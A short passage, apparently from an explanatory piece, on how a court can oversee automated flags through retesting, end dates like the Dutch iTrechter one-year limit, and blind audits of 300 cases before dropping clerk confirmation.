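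The flag should return only after it passes the tests it failed, on new cases. The court can also give every flag an end date, so that someone has to justify keeping it. Dutch police do this with iTrechter, where no search profile can run for more than a year.

Good audit results can also justify ending confirmation for a low-level flag, such as a fee reminder. A high confirmation rate isn't enough evidence, because the clerk may have been accepting the reminders without looking. A second person should check 300 of them blind. If no more than three are wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3%. The court should resume confirmation if later samples show more errors, or if it starts using the flag to refuse filings.
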